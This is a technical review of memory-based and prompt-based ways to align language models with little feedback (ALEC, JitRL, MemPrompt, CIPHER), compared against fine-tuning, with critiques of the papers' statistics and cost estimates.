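ALEC won more often than it lost in all nine comparisons. Five of the leads are too large to be due to chance. The other four could be due to chance: all three harmlessness results and the helpfulness result against ARGS. The paper's text describes the 53% to 11% result as one for harmlessness, but its table lists it under helpfulness.

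The judge's results differ most from the reward model's on harmlessness. By reward-model score, ALEC beat the base model 60.9% of the time and FUDGE beat it 46.5% of the time. When Command-R+ judged ALEC's replies against FUDGE's, 79% of the comparisons were ties, and ALEC's 24 wins against 18 losses could easily be luck. Llama-2-chat had already gone through safety training, so most of its replies were probably harmless whichever method selected them. Even when two replies are both acceptable, the reward model scores one higher, and the win rate counts that as a full win.

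For summaries, Command-R+ favored ALEC more than the reward model did, the reverse of the previous result. The reward model put ALEC and Controlled Decoding almost level, with win rates over the base model of 51.1% and 50.5%, while Command-R+ preferred ALEC by 44% to 7.5%.

The judge's instructions may have favoured longer replies, because they listed depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider for both harmlessness and helpfulness. In the paper's example, the question is "How often do you need your eyes checked?" The base model, ARGS and Controlled Decoding all reply that an AI has no eyes. ALEC treats the question as a request for advice and lists check-up intervals by age. Its reply is more useful to most people, but it is also several times as long as the others.

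Command-R+ did not judge replies from DPO or the base model, so this test cannot show whether ALEC improved on the base model's replies. No people judged ALEC's replies either. The clinic could fill both gaps cheaply by having a doctor compare 100 pairs of replies, each with one from ALEC and one from the base model in random order.

ALEC raised Llama-2's average reward on the harmlessness task from 0.7 to 0.9, which Do and colleagues describe as an increase of 28.57%. That percentage has no clear meaning, because only the difference between scores matters. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, a person would prefer the reply that scores 0.2 points higher about 55% of the time.

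### How much the results depend on the settings

ALEC's best result, 73.4% on Vicuna's harmlessness task, depends heavily on using five neighbours. The win rate is 12 points lower with three and 8 points lower with ten. The choice of test prompts can't easily explain these drops, since it should rarely make two win rates on the same 1,000 prompts differ by more than four points. Chance could still have affected which candidates the language model wrote. The paper reports one number for each setting and no spread over repeated runs.

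ALEC's lead on the three-task average is more robust than its results on individual tasks. Vicuna's average win rate with ALEC was 51.8% with one neighbour, 52.6% with three, 57.0% with ten and 56.4% with fifteen. All four are above the best rival's 50.9%, though with one or three neighbours the lead is too small to mean much. On harmlessness, ALEC with three neighbours did no better than ARGS with probabilities, which had a win rate of 61.7%.

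Do and colleagues describe a training set and a test set, but no separate set for choosing settings. If they picked five neighbours after seeing the test results, the 73.4% is partly due to picking the best of five attempts. But they used the same settings for all tasks and main models, which limits how much this tuning could have helped, and Llama-2 and Mistral did well without the extra tests run on Vicuna.

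With Llama-2, going from 100 labelled samples to 10,000 raised the harmlessness win rate by only about seven points, or roughly 3.5 points for each tenfold increase. Helpfulness peaked at 1,000 samples and then declined. A memory should normally improve as added samples bring its neighbours closer, so the decline may come from chance or from the updates that mix old scores with new ones.

Do and colleagues did not test the competing methods with 100 or 10,000 samples, and that comparison is needed to support the claim that memory has a special advantage when feedback is scarce. If DPO also stayed at 50% with 10,000 samples, the likely problem would be its training. If it overtook ALEC, a clinic could use the sample size at which that happened to decide when to switch from ALEC to DPO.

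### The cost of fifteen candidates

ALEC needs fewer labels but more computation for every reply. Almost all the extra computation comes from generating 15 candidate replies and using only one. The memory takes up about 85 megabytes for 10,000 samples, compared with some 14 gigabytes for a 7-billion-weight language model stored at 16 bits per weight. Do and colleagues found that a larger memory hardly slowed the system down.

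Fine-tuning costs more at the start and nothing extra afterwards, so which approach is cheaper depends on the number of prompts. If *F* is the one-off cost of fine-tuning, *B* the cost of building the memory, *K* the number of candidates, *c* the cost of writing one reply and *e* the cost of embedding and looking up the candidates, then fine-tuning becomes cheaper after

*N* = (*F* − *B*) / ((*K* − 1) × *c* + *e*)

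prompts. If *F* is smaller than *B*, fine-tuning is cheaper from the first prompt.

This rough estimate ignores *e* and counts the compute needed to write one reply as one unit. Building the memory takes 15,000 units, because the model writes 15 candidate replies for each of 1,000 prompts. For DPO, the model first writes 2,000 replies, which takes 2,000 units. By a common rule of thumb, training on text takes about three times as much compute as writing it, and DPO also runs the original model on each reply, which raises this to about four times. One training pass over the 2,000 replies therefore takes about 8,000 units, bringing the total for DPO to about 10,000.

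| Fine-tuning | Cost in replies | Break-even with 15 candidates | Break-even with 3 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pass | 10,000 | None: DPO is cheaper from the start | 3,500 prompts |
| DPO, three passes | 26,000 | About 790 prompts | 11,500 prompts |
| Ten trial runs of three passes | 242,000 | About 16,200 prompts | 119,500 prompts |

A clinic that gets 100 questions a day would pass the break-even point for ten trial runs in under six months. This estimate counts arithmetic, not money or time. Computers can generate several candidates in parallel quite efficiently, and fine-tuning needs machines with much more memory than running the model does. The doctors' time may also cost more than the computation for either method. At a minute each, 1,000 judgements take almost 17 hours, so the choice should depend on computation only for a busy service or when both methods need the same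 number of labels.

Generating fewer candidates is the simplest way to reduce computation. On Vicuna's harmlessness task, ALEC gained 13 points with three candidates, compared with 23 with fifteen. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) reports matching Best-of-*K* with 20 to 40% fewer queries when the prompt stays the same. That would reduce fifteen candidates to between nine and twelve, though the paper did not test the method with a memory as the scorer. *PALC* (Lee and In, 2026) instead adjusts the language model's scores for possible next tokens. It reports better results than most methods that leave the weights unchanged, at close to the base model's normal speed.

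ALEC needs only sampled text and its probabilities from the language model, so a clinic could use it with a model whose weights the clinic cannot change, as long as the supplier provides those probabilities. The calculation does not include this practical advantage.

### Replications and newer models

No one seems to have independently replicated ALEC, or tested it on a language model released after 2023. Van Dai Do's website links to code for three related projects but not for ALEC, so another team would have to rebuild the method from the paper, which omits details such as the number of DPO pairs and the exact sentence encoder. His ACL Anthology publication list, *Van Dai Do*, contains no follow-up. One of his 2026 papers there is about fine-tuning and reports matching other methods with up to 100 times fewer training samples by choosing which reasoning problems to train on and when.

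*MemReward* (2026) applies a related idea to a somewhat newer model, Qwen-2.5-3B, with a modest gain. It trains the model on questions with right and wrong answers, using true labels for 20% of the data. A trained neural network predicts the missing rewards from similar labelled questions, and the language model learns from those predictions. On 3,329 test questions, MemReward correctly answered 246 that its baseline got wrong, and missed 201 that the baseline got right. The net gain of 45 questions, or 1.4 percentage points, is just large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. The result supports sharing rewards between similar questions, but not ALEC's decision to leave the model's weights unchanged, because MemReward trains them.

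Mistral was the newest of ALEC's three main base models and had the smallest average gain. Three models are too few to show a trend, but there are reasons to expect stronger models to gain less. If a model's 15 candidates are all good and similar, selecting among them makes little difference, and a small sentence encoder may not detect the differences that remain. A clinic starting now would use a far more capable model than any of the three, so it should run its own small trial before relying on the published win rates.

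## Memory in agents that learn from task rewards

Suppose the clinic also wants an agent to book appointments on its website. An agent is a language model that works in steps. On a website, it reads a page, clicks a link or fills in a box, and repeats this until it finishes the task. A program can check whether the right appointment is in the calendar, so the clinic can reward the agent for success without asking a person to judge the result.

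Experiments with task rewards can show whether a store of past results improves an unchanged model and does so with less experience than fine-tuning needs. Some include fine-tuning baselines that clearly learned, which ALEC's tests lacked. But they can't show how many human judgements a memory needs, because a program scores the results consistently and at almost no cost. Agents' tasks also suit a memory unusually well. An agent sees the same pages many times and picks from a short list of actions, so the store often contains the exact action it is considering, which is rarely true of replies to patients.

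### How JitRL scores an action

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning*, describe a memory for agents called JitRL. After each attempt at a task, a language model acting as evaluator reads the record and gives every step a reward *r*. The return of step *t* adds up the rewards from that step onwards, with later ones counting less:

*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

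JitRL stores the state, the action and the return. For websites, the state is mainly the page's address, with names and numbers replaced by placeholders, so the pages for editing two customers count as the same. JitRL finds similar states by counting shared words. When Li and colleagues tried embeddings in text games, the results fluctuated because different places with similar descriptions had similar embeddings. The two drafts about a child's fever would cause the same problem.

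To choose an action, JitRL retrieves up to ten similar entries. It averages all their returns to get *V*, the value of the state, and averages the returns of the entries with action *a* to get *Q*(*a*). The difference is the action's advantage:

*A*(*a*) = *Q*(*a*) − *V*

JitRL then adds β × *A*(*a*) to the language model's own score for the action and converts the new scores into probabilities.

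For example, an agent has to find customer reviews in a shop's administration pages. The language model scores the "Catalog" link 0.90 and the "Marketing" link 0.70, as in one of Li and colleagues' cases. Suppose the memory supplies five entries with the returns below. These returns average 0.4, and β is 1.

| | Catalog | Marketing |
|---|---|---|
| Past returns | −2, −1, 0 | 2, 3 |
| Average return | −1.0 | 2.5 |
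| Advantage | −1.4 | 2.1 |
| Advantage after scaling | −0.67 | 1.00 |
| Score, before and after | 0.90 → 0.23 | 0.70 → 1.70 |
| Probability, before and after | 55% → 19% | 45% → 81% |

The scaling step divides every advantage by the largest absolute advantage, which is 2.1 here. This keeps the numbers stable but discards information about how strong the evidence is. If the two links had average returns of 0.01 and −0.01, one of them would still receive the full adjustment.

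An action with no stored results usually gets a *Q* of 0. That lowers its score in the example, where *V* is positive, and raises it in places where past attempts went badly. JitRL therefore favours untried actions mainly when the known ones have failed. It also gives untried actions a larger bonus 5% of the time on websites and 65% of the time in text games.

### An exact solution for any estimates

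The addition rule solves the KL-regularised objective used in fine-tuning, with the advantage as the reward. The price of moving away from the original model is now 1/β instead of β, so a larger β allows larger changes. As in fine-tuning, the best probabilities are the original ones, π₀(*a*), multiplied by an exponential:

π\*(*a*) = π₀(*a*) × e^(β*A*(*a*)) / *Z*

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, note that for any probabilities π the objective equals

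(1/β) × log *Z* − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best choice. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into the addition that JitRL performs.

The proof holds for any list of advantages, even random numbers, so it does not show whether the estimates are good. Li and colleagues also prove that the estimates approach the true values as the memory grows. That proof assumes that the number of neighbours grows without limit, that every action keeps appearing among them, that the agent's behaviour changes ever more slowly, and that the stored returns are right on average. The experiments used ten neighbours and rewards from a language model, which may have consistent biases.

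JitRL's implementation also departs from the formula by adding actions that appear in the retrieved entries but not among the model's suggestions, and giving them a starting score of 0. In the version that uses log-probabilities as scores, 0 corresponds to a probability of 100%, so these actions start with a score at least as high as the model's top suggestion.

### JitRL and WebRL on the same language model

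WebArena is a set of working copies of websites, including a shop, its administration pages, a Reddit forum, GitLab and a map. *WebAgent-R1* (2025) describes the usual split of WebArena's tasks into 165 for testing, called WebArena-Lite, and 647 for training. WebRL, the main fine-tuning baseline, generates new training tasks from those the agent failed. A trained reward model classifies each attempt as a success or failure, and reinforcement learning updates the agent's weights. WebRL and JitRL optimise the same KL-regularised objective but differ in how they estimate advantages and where they store what they learn.

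Li and colleagues report 60.0% for JitRL and 46.1% for WebRL as their main result. But JitRL ran on Google's Gemini-2.5-flash and WebRL on Llama-3.1-70B, and JitRL's figure is for its fifth attempt at each test task. In two comparisons in the appendices, both methods use the same language model.

| Language model | Practice on the test tasks | JitRL | WebRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash for JitRL, Llama-3.1-70B for WebRL | JitRL only | 60.0% | 46.1% |
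| Llama-3.1-8B for both | Both, five attempts per task | 33.0% | 27.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B for both | Neither | 40.9% | 46.1% |

JitRL did better when both methods had only a few attempts at each test task, and WebRL did better when both learned from the separate training tasks. This fits the idea that memory has the advantage when experience is scarce. But with 165 tasks, chance could easily produce a difference of five or six points in either direction. Li and colleagues do not report a task-by-task comparison, which might detect a smaller difference. The two methods' results for individual sites also seem to cover different numbers of tasks. With the 8-billion-weight model, JitRL's 28.57% on the administration pages fits 10 tasks out of 35, while WebRL's 38.89% fits 14 out of 36.

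Much of JitRL's 14-point lead probably comes from Gemini. Without a memory, Gemini completed 36% of tasks across all of WebArena, while Llama-3.1-70B completed 12.7% of WebArena-Lite without training. The two figures cover different sets of tasks, but the gap between them is larger than JitRL's lead.

The automatic scorer adds more uncertainty. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, checked by hand the GPT-5.5 attempts that the scorer had marked as failures. They found that some had succeeded, and that the scorer's mistakes had lowered the success rate by 5.5 to 8.5 points, as much as the gap between JitRL and WebRL on the same model. GPT-5.5 scored only 26 to 31% in their set-up before correction, even though it is much newer than Gemini-2.5-flash. Scores from different set-ups are therefore a poor guide to which method is better.

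The 70-billion-weight comparison is still encouraging for memory. JitRL achieved about five-sixths of WebRL's improvement over the untrained model, at a stated cost of $200, compared with $9,900 for WebRL. Part of JitRL's improvement may come from its prompts, which ask the model to propose and explain several actions before choosing one. Running JitRL on Llama with an empty memory would separate the effect of the prompts from that of the memory, but neither same-model comparison includes that test.

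In a better-controlled comparison, Gemini's success rate across WebArena rose from 36.3% without a memory to 51.4% on the fifth attempt with JitRL. On the two sites where Li and colleagues tested other models, JitRL raised GPT-5-mini's success rate by 11 to 14 points and DeepSeek-V3.2's by 18 to 22.

### Transfer to new tasks

A clinic's agent would rarely get five attempts at the same booking. Li and colleagues therefore ran a test in which JitRL could retrieve only entries from other tasks. The table compares Gemini's success rates in that test with its rates on the fifth attempt in the main experiment.

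| Site | No memory | Memory of other tasks | Fifth attempt, full memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop administration | 37.0% | 48.4% | 56.6% |
| GitLab | 37.3% | 38.7% | 45.0% |
| Map | 31.2% | 35.8% | 42.2% |
| Reddit | 36.4% | 55.0% | 62.0% |
| Shopping | 23.4% | 37.0% | 45.8% |

Memory entries from other tasks raised the success rate by 11 to 19 points on three sites but by less than five on GitLab and the map. Full memory, which also includes earlier attempts at the same task, added another six to nine points on every site. An entry that records where to find a site's customer reviews can help with many tasks, while the route to one map location is less reusable.

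Most of JitRL's gain also remained when Li and colleagues put the retrieved information in the prompt instead of adding advantages to the model's scores. On the administration pages, the average success rate over five attempts was 39.5% without a memory, 48.4% with the information in the prompt and 52.3% with adjusted scores. On Reddit, the figures were 39.6%, 54.6% and 57.6%. Putting the information in the prompt therefore achieved 70 to 80% of the improvement, and the mathematically exact score adjustment added three or four points.

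### Where the step rewards come from

On websites, a language model evaluator scores each action from −3 (clearly harmful) to +3 (clearly useful). With γ set to 0.1, an action's return depends almost entirely on its own score, so the memory mostly contains the evaluator's judgements rather than task outcomes. Suppose the evaluator gives a click −1 and the next step, which completes the task, +3. The click's return is −1 + 0.1 × 3 = −0.7, and this stored value will count against the click even though it led to success.

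These judgements may explain part of JitRL's advantage, since the evaluator can recognize a useful click even in a failed attempt. Li and colleagues acknowledge that wrong step rewards may make the agent worse, but they do not test JitRL with the final outcome as its only reward.

Having a person score every step would quickly exceed the clinic's label budget. WebArena tasks took an average of 6.3 steps, so five attempts at each of 165 tasks would need about 5,200 scores. If the person scored only finished attempts, as in ALEC, 825 scores would be enough, but JitRL would have no direct information about which steps helped.

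The stated costs of WebRL and JitRL cover different things. WebRL's $9,900 paid for 154 hours of training on 16 GPUs, which together cost $64 an hour, while JitRL's $290 paid for using a commercial model. The agent without a memory cost $200 on the same basis, so the memory added $90. As with ALEC, that extra cost recurs with use. If each further round of tasks also added $90, the extra cost would equal WebRL's training bill after 110 rounds. The claimed saving of more than thirtyfold therefore applies to getting started, and would shrink if a service ran for years.

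### Text games and a tuned GRPO baseline

Li and colleagues also tested JitRL on Jericho, a set of text adventure games in which the player types commands and earns points. They compared it with GRPO (group relative policy optimization). GRPO has the model play a game several times, compares each result with the group's average, and updates the weights to make the better playthroughs more likely. The table gives average scores over 50 episodes for JitRL and 50 training steps for GRPO.

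| Game | GRPO, Qwen3-32B | JitRL, Qwen3-32B | JitRL, Gemini-2.5-flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 13.6 | 20.8 | 25.9 |
| Zork1 | 16.2 | 42.1 | 53.0 |
| Zork3 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 3.1 |

JitRL scored highest on all three games when the methods used the same language model. But the GRPO baseline was badly tuned. On Zork1, raising the learning rate tenfold increased one GRPO configuration's score from 17.1 to 25.5 with no additional games. Another configuration, with the higher learning rate and eight times as many games per update, reached 40.7. The same concern about tuning applies to DPO in ALEC's tests.

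Li and colleagues compare tuned GRPO's 40.7 with a JitRL score of 53.0, which they attribute to the same Qwen model. Their tables show that JitRL scored 53.0 with Gemini and 42.1 with Qwen. Tuned GRPO therefore almost matched JitRL's average with Qwen on the one game where they tuned it.

The best GRPO run played 3,200 games, while JitRL played 50. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that a memory-based method can learn from fewer attempts, although JitRL also had the evaluator's step scores. GRPO's average includes its weak early games, and its score settled near 55 over the last 20 training steps. The paper gives no final score for JitRL with Qwen, so fine-tuning may have produced the better final player.

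### Fine-tuning on the contents of a memory

Memory and fine-tuning can also work together. Yan and colleagues store each state and action with the highest return obtained so far, as in episodic control. The language model proposes five or ten actions, the memory estimates their values from the 20 nearest entries, and the agent picks high-valued actions more often. The researchers periodically fine-tune the language model on the stored actions, weighting each one in proportion to e^(value/τ). In one version of ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, τ was 0.2, so an action with a value of 1 counted 148 times as much as one with a value of 0.

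Fine-tuning improves the actions the agent proposes, and the memory helps it choose the better ones. Those actions then become training examples.

After the same number of steps in ALFWorld, the combination of memory and fine-tuning earned more reward than a memory with an unchanged language model. It also did better than a version in which the model proposed only one action, so that the memory supplied training examples but could not influence the choice. Training included only six rounds of fine-tuning.

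After training, Yan and colleagues separated the two parts and tested them on tasks the agent had practised and on new ones. They used the memory to choose among five proposed actions.

| Agent | Practised tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10% | 19% |
| Original model with memory | 65% | 22% |
| Fine-tuned model | 85% | 59% |
| Fine-tuned model with memory | 95% | 81% |

On new tasks, the memory added only three points to the original model's score but 22 to the fine-tuned model's, probably because the original model proposed few good actions to choose from. A trained value network used instead of the memory added nothing to the fine-tuned model's score on these tasks, which suggests that the stored examples generalized better than the network did.

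The 22-point gain is uncertain because the test set was apparently small. The percentages fit a set of 37 new tasks, of which the fine-tuned model would have completed 30 with the memory and 22 without it. The combination's success rate was also only 62 to 68% with 10, 15 or 20 proposed actions. The memory may have scored some of the additional actions too highly, as an imperfect scorer does in Best-of-*K*.

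Training the embedding on the returns made little difference here, unlike in some Atari games.

### Training a model to use retrieved examples

*Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores whole attempts at a task instead of estimated values. A scripted expert produced the attempts, and the system places the two most similar ones in the language model's prompt. The experiments therefore test how well a model uses examples rather than learns from rewards.

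The researchers fine-tuned models on some types of task from ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, then tested them on both those types and new ones. ScienceWorld is a text game based on elementary-school science. The table gives the success rates for Ministral 3-8B, which has 8 billion weights.

| Version | ALFWorld, trained types | ALFWorld, new types | ScienceWorld, trained types | ScienceWorld, new types |
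|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval only | 54.8% | 47.5% | 43.5% | 18.8% |
| Fine-tuning only | 98.6% | 34.4% | 38.8% | 15.6% |
| Retrieval added after fine-tuning | 97.3% | 67.2% | 54.1% | 28.1% |
| Retrieval during fine-tuning as well | 97.3% | 88.5% | 58.8% | 42.2% |

The largest gains are on new types of task, but for those tests the memory contained expert attempts at the new types, which the model trained without retrieval had never seen. Fine-tuning a model on the same attempts would have made the comparison fair. The gap between the last two rows is better evidence, because both versions could retrieve the same attempts. Training the model to use retrieved examples raised the success rate by 21 points on ALFWorld and 14 on ScienceWorld.

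For the task types used in training, the methods had much more equal experience, since the memory held attempts from the training set itself. On ScienceWorld, training with retrieval beat fine-tuning alone by 7 to 24 points and retrieval alone by 15 to 31 points across all four language models. On ALFWorld, three of the models scored about one point lower with it than with fine-tuning alone, which had already brought two of them close to 100%. Gemma 3-4B, the weakest model, gained 25 points. Adding a memory to fine-tuning therefore seems to help most when fine-tuning alone leaves many tasks unsolved.

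Gemma also did not share the gains on new types of task. On ScienceWorld, it completed about 6% of these tasks whether it had retrieval, fine-tuning or both. A memory of examples can help only if the model has some ability to follow a relevant example.

In another test, the system retrieved only the agent's own previous attempt. Ministral had failed all 61 of its first attempts at the new task types in ALFWorld, but the version trained with retrieval did substantially better on a second attempt after reading the failed one. On ScienceWorld, reading its own earlier attempts made the agent perform worse.

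### Past rewards as a baseline in training

A memory can also improve training without being part of the finished system. *Kernelized Advantage Estimation* (KAE; Gong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to models that solve mathematics problems. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for the group of answers sampled for the same problem. If the group is small, that average is unreliable. KAE also includes rewards from earlier training steps on the same problem, giving more weight to recent ones because the model has changed less since then.

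Suppose the model solves a problem half the time and writes four answers per step. For each answer, the average reward of the other three typically differs from the model's true success rate by 0.29. Adding the sixteen rewards from the previous four steps, with equal weight, would reduce that error to 0.11. The real benefit is smaller because older rewards count less and the model's success rate keeps changing.

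Gong and colleagues measured a 64 to 73% reduction in the squared error of the average, compared with GRPO. But the squared error of the gradient, which determines how the weights change, fell by only 5 to 9%. Most of the gradient's noise comes from which answers the model happens to write, and even a perfect average would not remove that noise.

The gain in accuracy was modest too. Across six mathematics tests, a 7-billion-weight model trained on one set of problems averaged 41.5% with KAE and 40.1% with GRPO. With a larger set of problems, the averages were 44.5% and 42.9%. The model wrote the same number of answers per problem at each step and trained for the same number of steps under both methods, so it had nearly equal experience with each. However, Gong and colleagues give a single result for each method, and the differences are small enough that another training run might change them.

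KAE also worked through the same batch of problems for eight or ten steps in a row, so that past rewards would still be relevant. When GRPO followed the same schedule, KAE was still more accurate after about the first 30 steps, so the past rewards seem to help beyond the effect of repetition. In a clinic, doctors would have to score new replies to the same questions many times. At four replies per step and ten steps per question, 1,000 labels would cover only 25 questions.

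## Keeping feedback as text in the prompt

The clinic could also put its doctors' feedback into the prompt. This works with any model that accepts text, including commercial services that don't expose their models' weights or probabilities. It may work nearly as well as adjusting the model's scores, since JitRL kept most of its gain when the retrieved results went into the prompt instead. The clinic could store example answers, corrections to past replies, or general lessons drawn from many judgements.

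### Example answers

A language model tends to continue the pattern of the text it is given. If the prompt contains several questions with good answers, followed by a new question, even a model trained only to predict text will often answer in the same manner. Researchers call this in-context learning.

Han (2023), in *In-Context Alignment*, tested this approach on a 13-billion-weight version of Llama-2 that had not been trained to follow instructions. The store held 9,716 questions from a public collection, each with an answer by GPT-3.5. For each new question, an embedding model found the most similar stored questions. Han put as many of them as would fit into 3,000 tokens before the new question, with the most similar last. GPT-4 then compared the model's responses to 300 test prompts with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model trained to follow instructions.

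| Examples in the prompt | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 11.4% |
| About 11, chosen at random | 62.9% |
| About 9, chosen for similarity | 78.4% |

Random examples produced three-quarters of the gain, so the model mostly needed to see what an answer looks like. Choosing examples similar to the question added another 15 points, but Han needed the whole store to find them. A clinic with 50 stored answers would often have none close to a new question.

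Guanaco, a model of the same size that other researchers had fine-tuned on about 9,000 examples, won 76.9% of the time. It started from the weaker Llama-1, so the near-tie doesn't show that nine examples in a prompt work as well as 9,000 in training. The result is also dated, because any model the clinic would choose today already follows instructions, so adding examples would no longer be improving on an 11% baseline.

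### The same examples in the prompt and in training

A fair comparison gives both methods the same base model and the same examples. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) reports one with Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, again before instruction training. The examples came from a set of 4,000 high-quality, machine-written questions and answers. The researchers put between 3 and about 250 of them in the prompt, up to the limit of each model's context, and fine-tuned on between 3 and 4,000. They tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10.

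On the first questions, the two methods did equally well with Mistral up to 50 examples, and beyond that fine-tuning kept improving. With Llama, keeping feedback in the prompt did better for 3 to 30 examples. Fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match the best result the prompt method reached with 20 or 30, about a hundred times as many.

This is stronger evidence for leaving the weights unchanged than ALEC's comparison with DPO, because here the fine-tuning clearly worked. But it comes from tests with example answers, which take doctors longer to produce than scores or choices. The clinic could turn judgements into examples by showing the model the replies its doctors rated highest, but Zhao and colleagues did not test that.

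Adding examples to the prompt stopped helping after 10 to 30, even when there was room for many more. This may be partly because the examples mainly convey a style, which a model can pick up from a few. When Zhao and colleagues deleted the questions from a three-example prompt and kept only the answers, Llama scored 6.83, compared with 6.95 with the full prompt and 6.25 with no examples.

Fine-tuning on single questions and answers also improved the model's answers to follow-up questions. When the same examples were put in the prompt instead, the answers to follow-ups got worse as more examples were added, until they were worse than with no examples. Zhao and colleagues then tried examples that included a follow-up. The table gives Llama's scores.

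| Prompt | First question | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6.25 | 5.17 |
| Three single-question examples | 6.95 | 5.31 |
| The same three, extended with follow-ups | 7.31 | 6.44 |
| Three single-question examples and three with follow-ups | 7.22 | 6.71 |
| No examples, Meta's own fine-tuned version | 8.27 | 7.73 |

Examples with follow-ups repaired much of the damage, but using six instead of three did not help further. The last row reflects far more data than any other row, so it shows how much improvement was still possible but cannot show which method uses data better.

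Choosing the examples carefully also helped. Zhao and colleagues tried 100 candidates as a fourth example, and the best one raised Llama's first-question score from 6.95 to 7.61. But they had to grade answers to the whole benchmark for every candidate, which took about 8,000 verdicts in total. Choosing examples this way can require more labels than a fine-tuning run if somebody has to judge the results of each trial.

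Newer models can use examples to learn about a particular person. In *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory*, Hassell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked six models which of two films, books, games or anime titles a user was more likely to have chosen. For each question, they showed the model the five most similar of that user's 25 labelled choices. GPT-5's average accuracy rose from 52.5%, close to chance, to 69.2%, while the older and smaller GPT-4o mini stayed at about 55.5%. Stronger models seem to gain more accuracy from the same few labels, but the study did not compare them with a fine-tuned model.

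### Corrections and edits

A doctor who sees a bad reply can often say what went wrong, which is more informative than a low score. *MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) stores such remarks for GPT-3. The model outputs an answer to each question along with an interpretation of the question. Suppose a patient asks how long she should stay off after an operation, and the model interprets this as a question about stopping a medicine. The doctor notes that it is about time off work.

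MemPrompt stores the note under the patient's question. When another patient asks something similar, it retrieves the note and adds it to the prompt, which also contains a few worked examples of how to follow such notes. A filter is meant to drop notes that don't apply. The person who corrects the model only has to know what the question meant, not the right answer.

Madaan and colleagues report substantial gains in accuracy on two kinds of word puzzle and two kinds of moral judgement. But their user was simulated and took each correction from the data set, so the notes were always right. The method also relies on a fixed model making the same mistake on similar questions. If the clinic replaced its model, its notes could describe mistakes the new one doesn't make.

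Doctors who check drafts before sending them also give feedback without being asked, because they edit what they dislike. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, use these edits both as the source of learning and as the measure of its cost. The cost of a reply is its edit distance, the smallest number of tokens that somebody must insert, delete or replace to get from the draft to the final version. Changing "Take one tablet daily" to "Take two tablets daily" costs 2 if each word is one token. Their framework, PRELUDE, tries to minimize the total over all *T* replies:

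total cost = Δ(draft₁, final₁) + Δ(draft₂, final₂) + … + Δ(draft_T, final_T)

For the clinic, edit distance may be a better unit than the label, since a reply that needs no changes takes almost no effort beyond reading it. But edit distance measures only how much typing a correction takes, so fixing a dangerous dose can have an edit distance of 2, while rewording a friendly closing sentence has one of 15.

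CIPHER, the method they propose, learns from an edit in three steps:

1. If the edit distance exceeds a small threshold, a language model writes a short description of the preference that would explain the changes, such as "bullet points, brief".
2. CIPHER stores the description with an embedding of the request.
3. For a new request, it retrieves the descriptions from the one or five most similar past requests, has the language model merge them if there are several, and adds the result to the prompt.

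If the edits fall below the threshold, CIPHER stores the description it used for the draft. If a doctor in a hurry sends a mediocre draft unchanged, CIPHER therefore stores the description that produced it, as though the doctor had confirmed it.

To test CIPHER, Gao and colleagues used GPT-4 both to write summaries and emails and to play the user who edited them. The user's hidden preference depended on the kind of document. For example, summaries of Wikipedia pages had to use bullet points, and summaries of news articles had to read like stories for young children. The summary test used five kinds of document and the email test used four, with 200 requests in each test. The table gives the total edit distance, averaged over three runs.

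| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description for all documents | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five similar past edits in the prompt | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER, merging five descriptions | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| True preference in the prompt | 6,573 | 1,851 |

The last row is the best result any method can be expected to reach. By that measure, CIPHER achieved 37% of the possible saving on summaries and 72% on emails. It did better than showing the model the past edits and, for the summaries, used 300,000 tokens instead of 800,000. When it failed, the description most often missed part of the preference, such as the wish for brevity.

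The tests with people were small. Seven people compared 15 pairs of summaries, and in 11 pairs the majority preferred CIPHER's summary to the one based on past edits, a result that could be due to chance. They also judged by a preference that the researchers gave them, not their own. Gao and colleagues point out that a draft and its edited version form a comparison that DPO can use, but they did not fine-tune a model on the edits. Their results show that text in a prompt can reduce editing, but not that it does so with less feedback than training would need.

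### Lessons written by the model

CIPHER keeps a separate description for every past request. In *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (Gallego, 2026), the model instead turns the written feedback on each piece of writing into general advice, then saves the advice in a new text file or revises an existing one. Before the next task, it lists the file names and reads the files that look relevant.

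The feedback came from another language model that scored the writing against a hidden list of three to seven criteria. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro each did three tasks in a row for each of five kinds of writing. After two rounds of feedback, they matched or exceeded the scores they got when they could see the criteria and criticized and rewrote every draft. Two rounds is very little feedback, but each round contained comments on several criteria, so together they gave far more information than two labels would.

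In a longer run of 12 mixed tasks, Claude averaged 0.78 with the notebook and 0.52 without the notebook or any feedback. Gallego counted only the final task of each kind, so each average apparently comes from five scores. The baseline didn't use feedback at all, so the experiment doesn't show that files work better than, say, CIPHER's retrieved descriptions.

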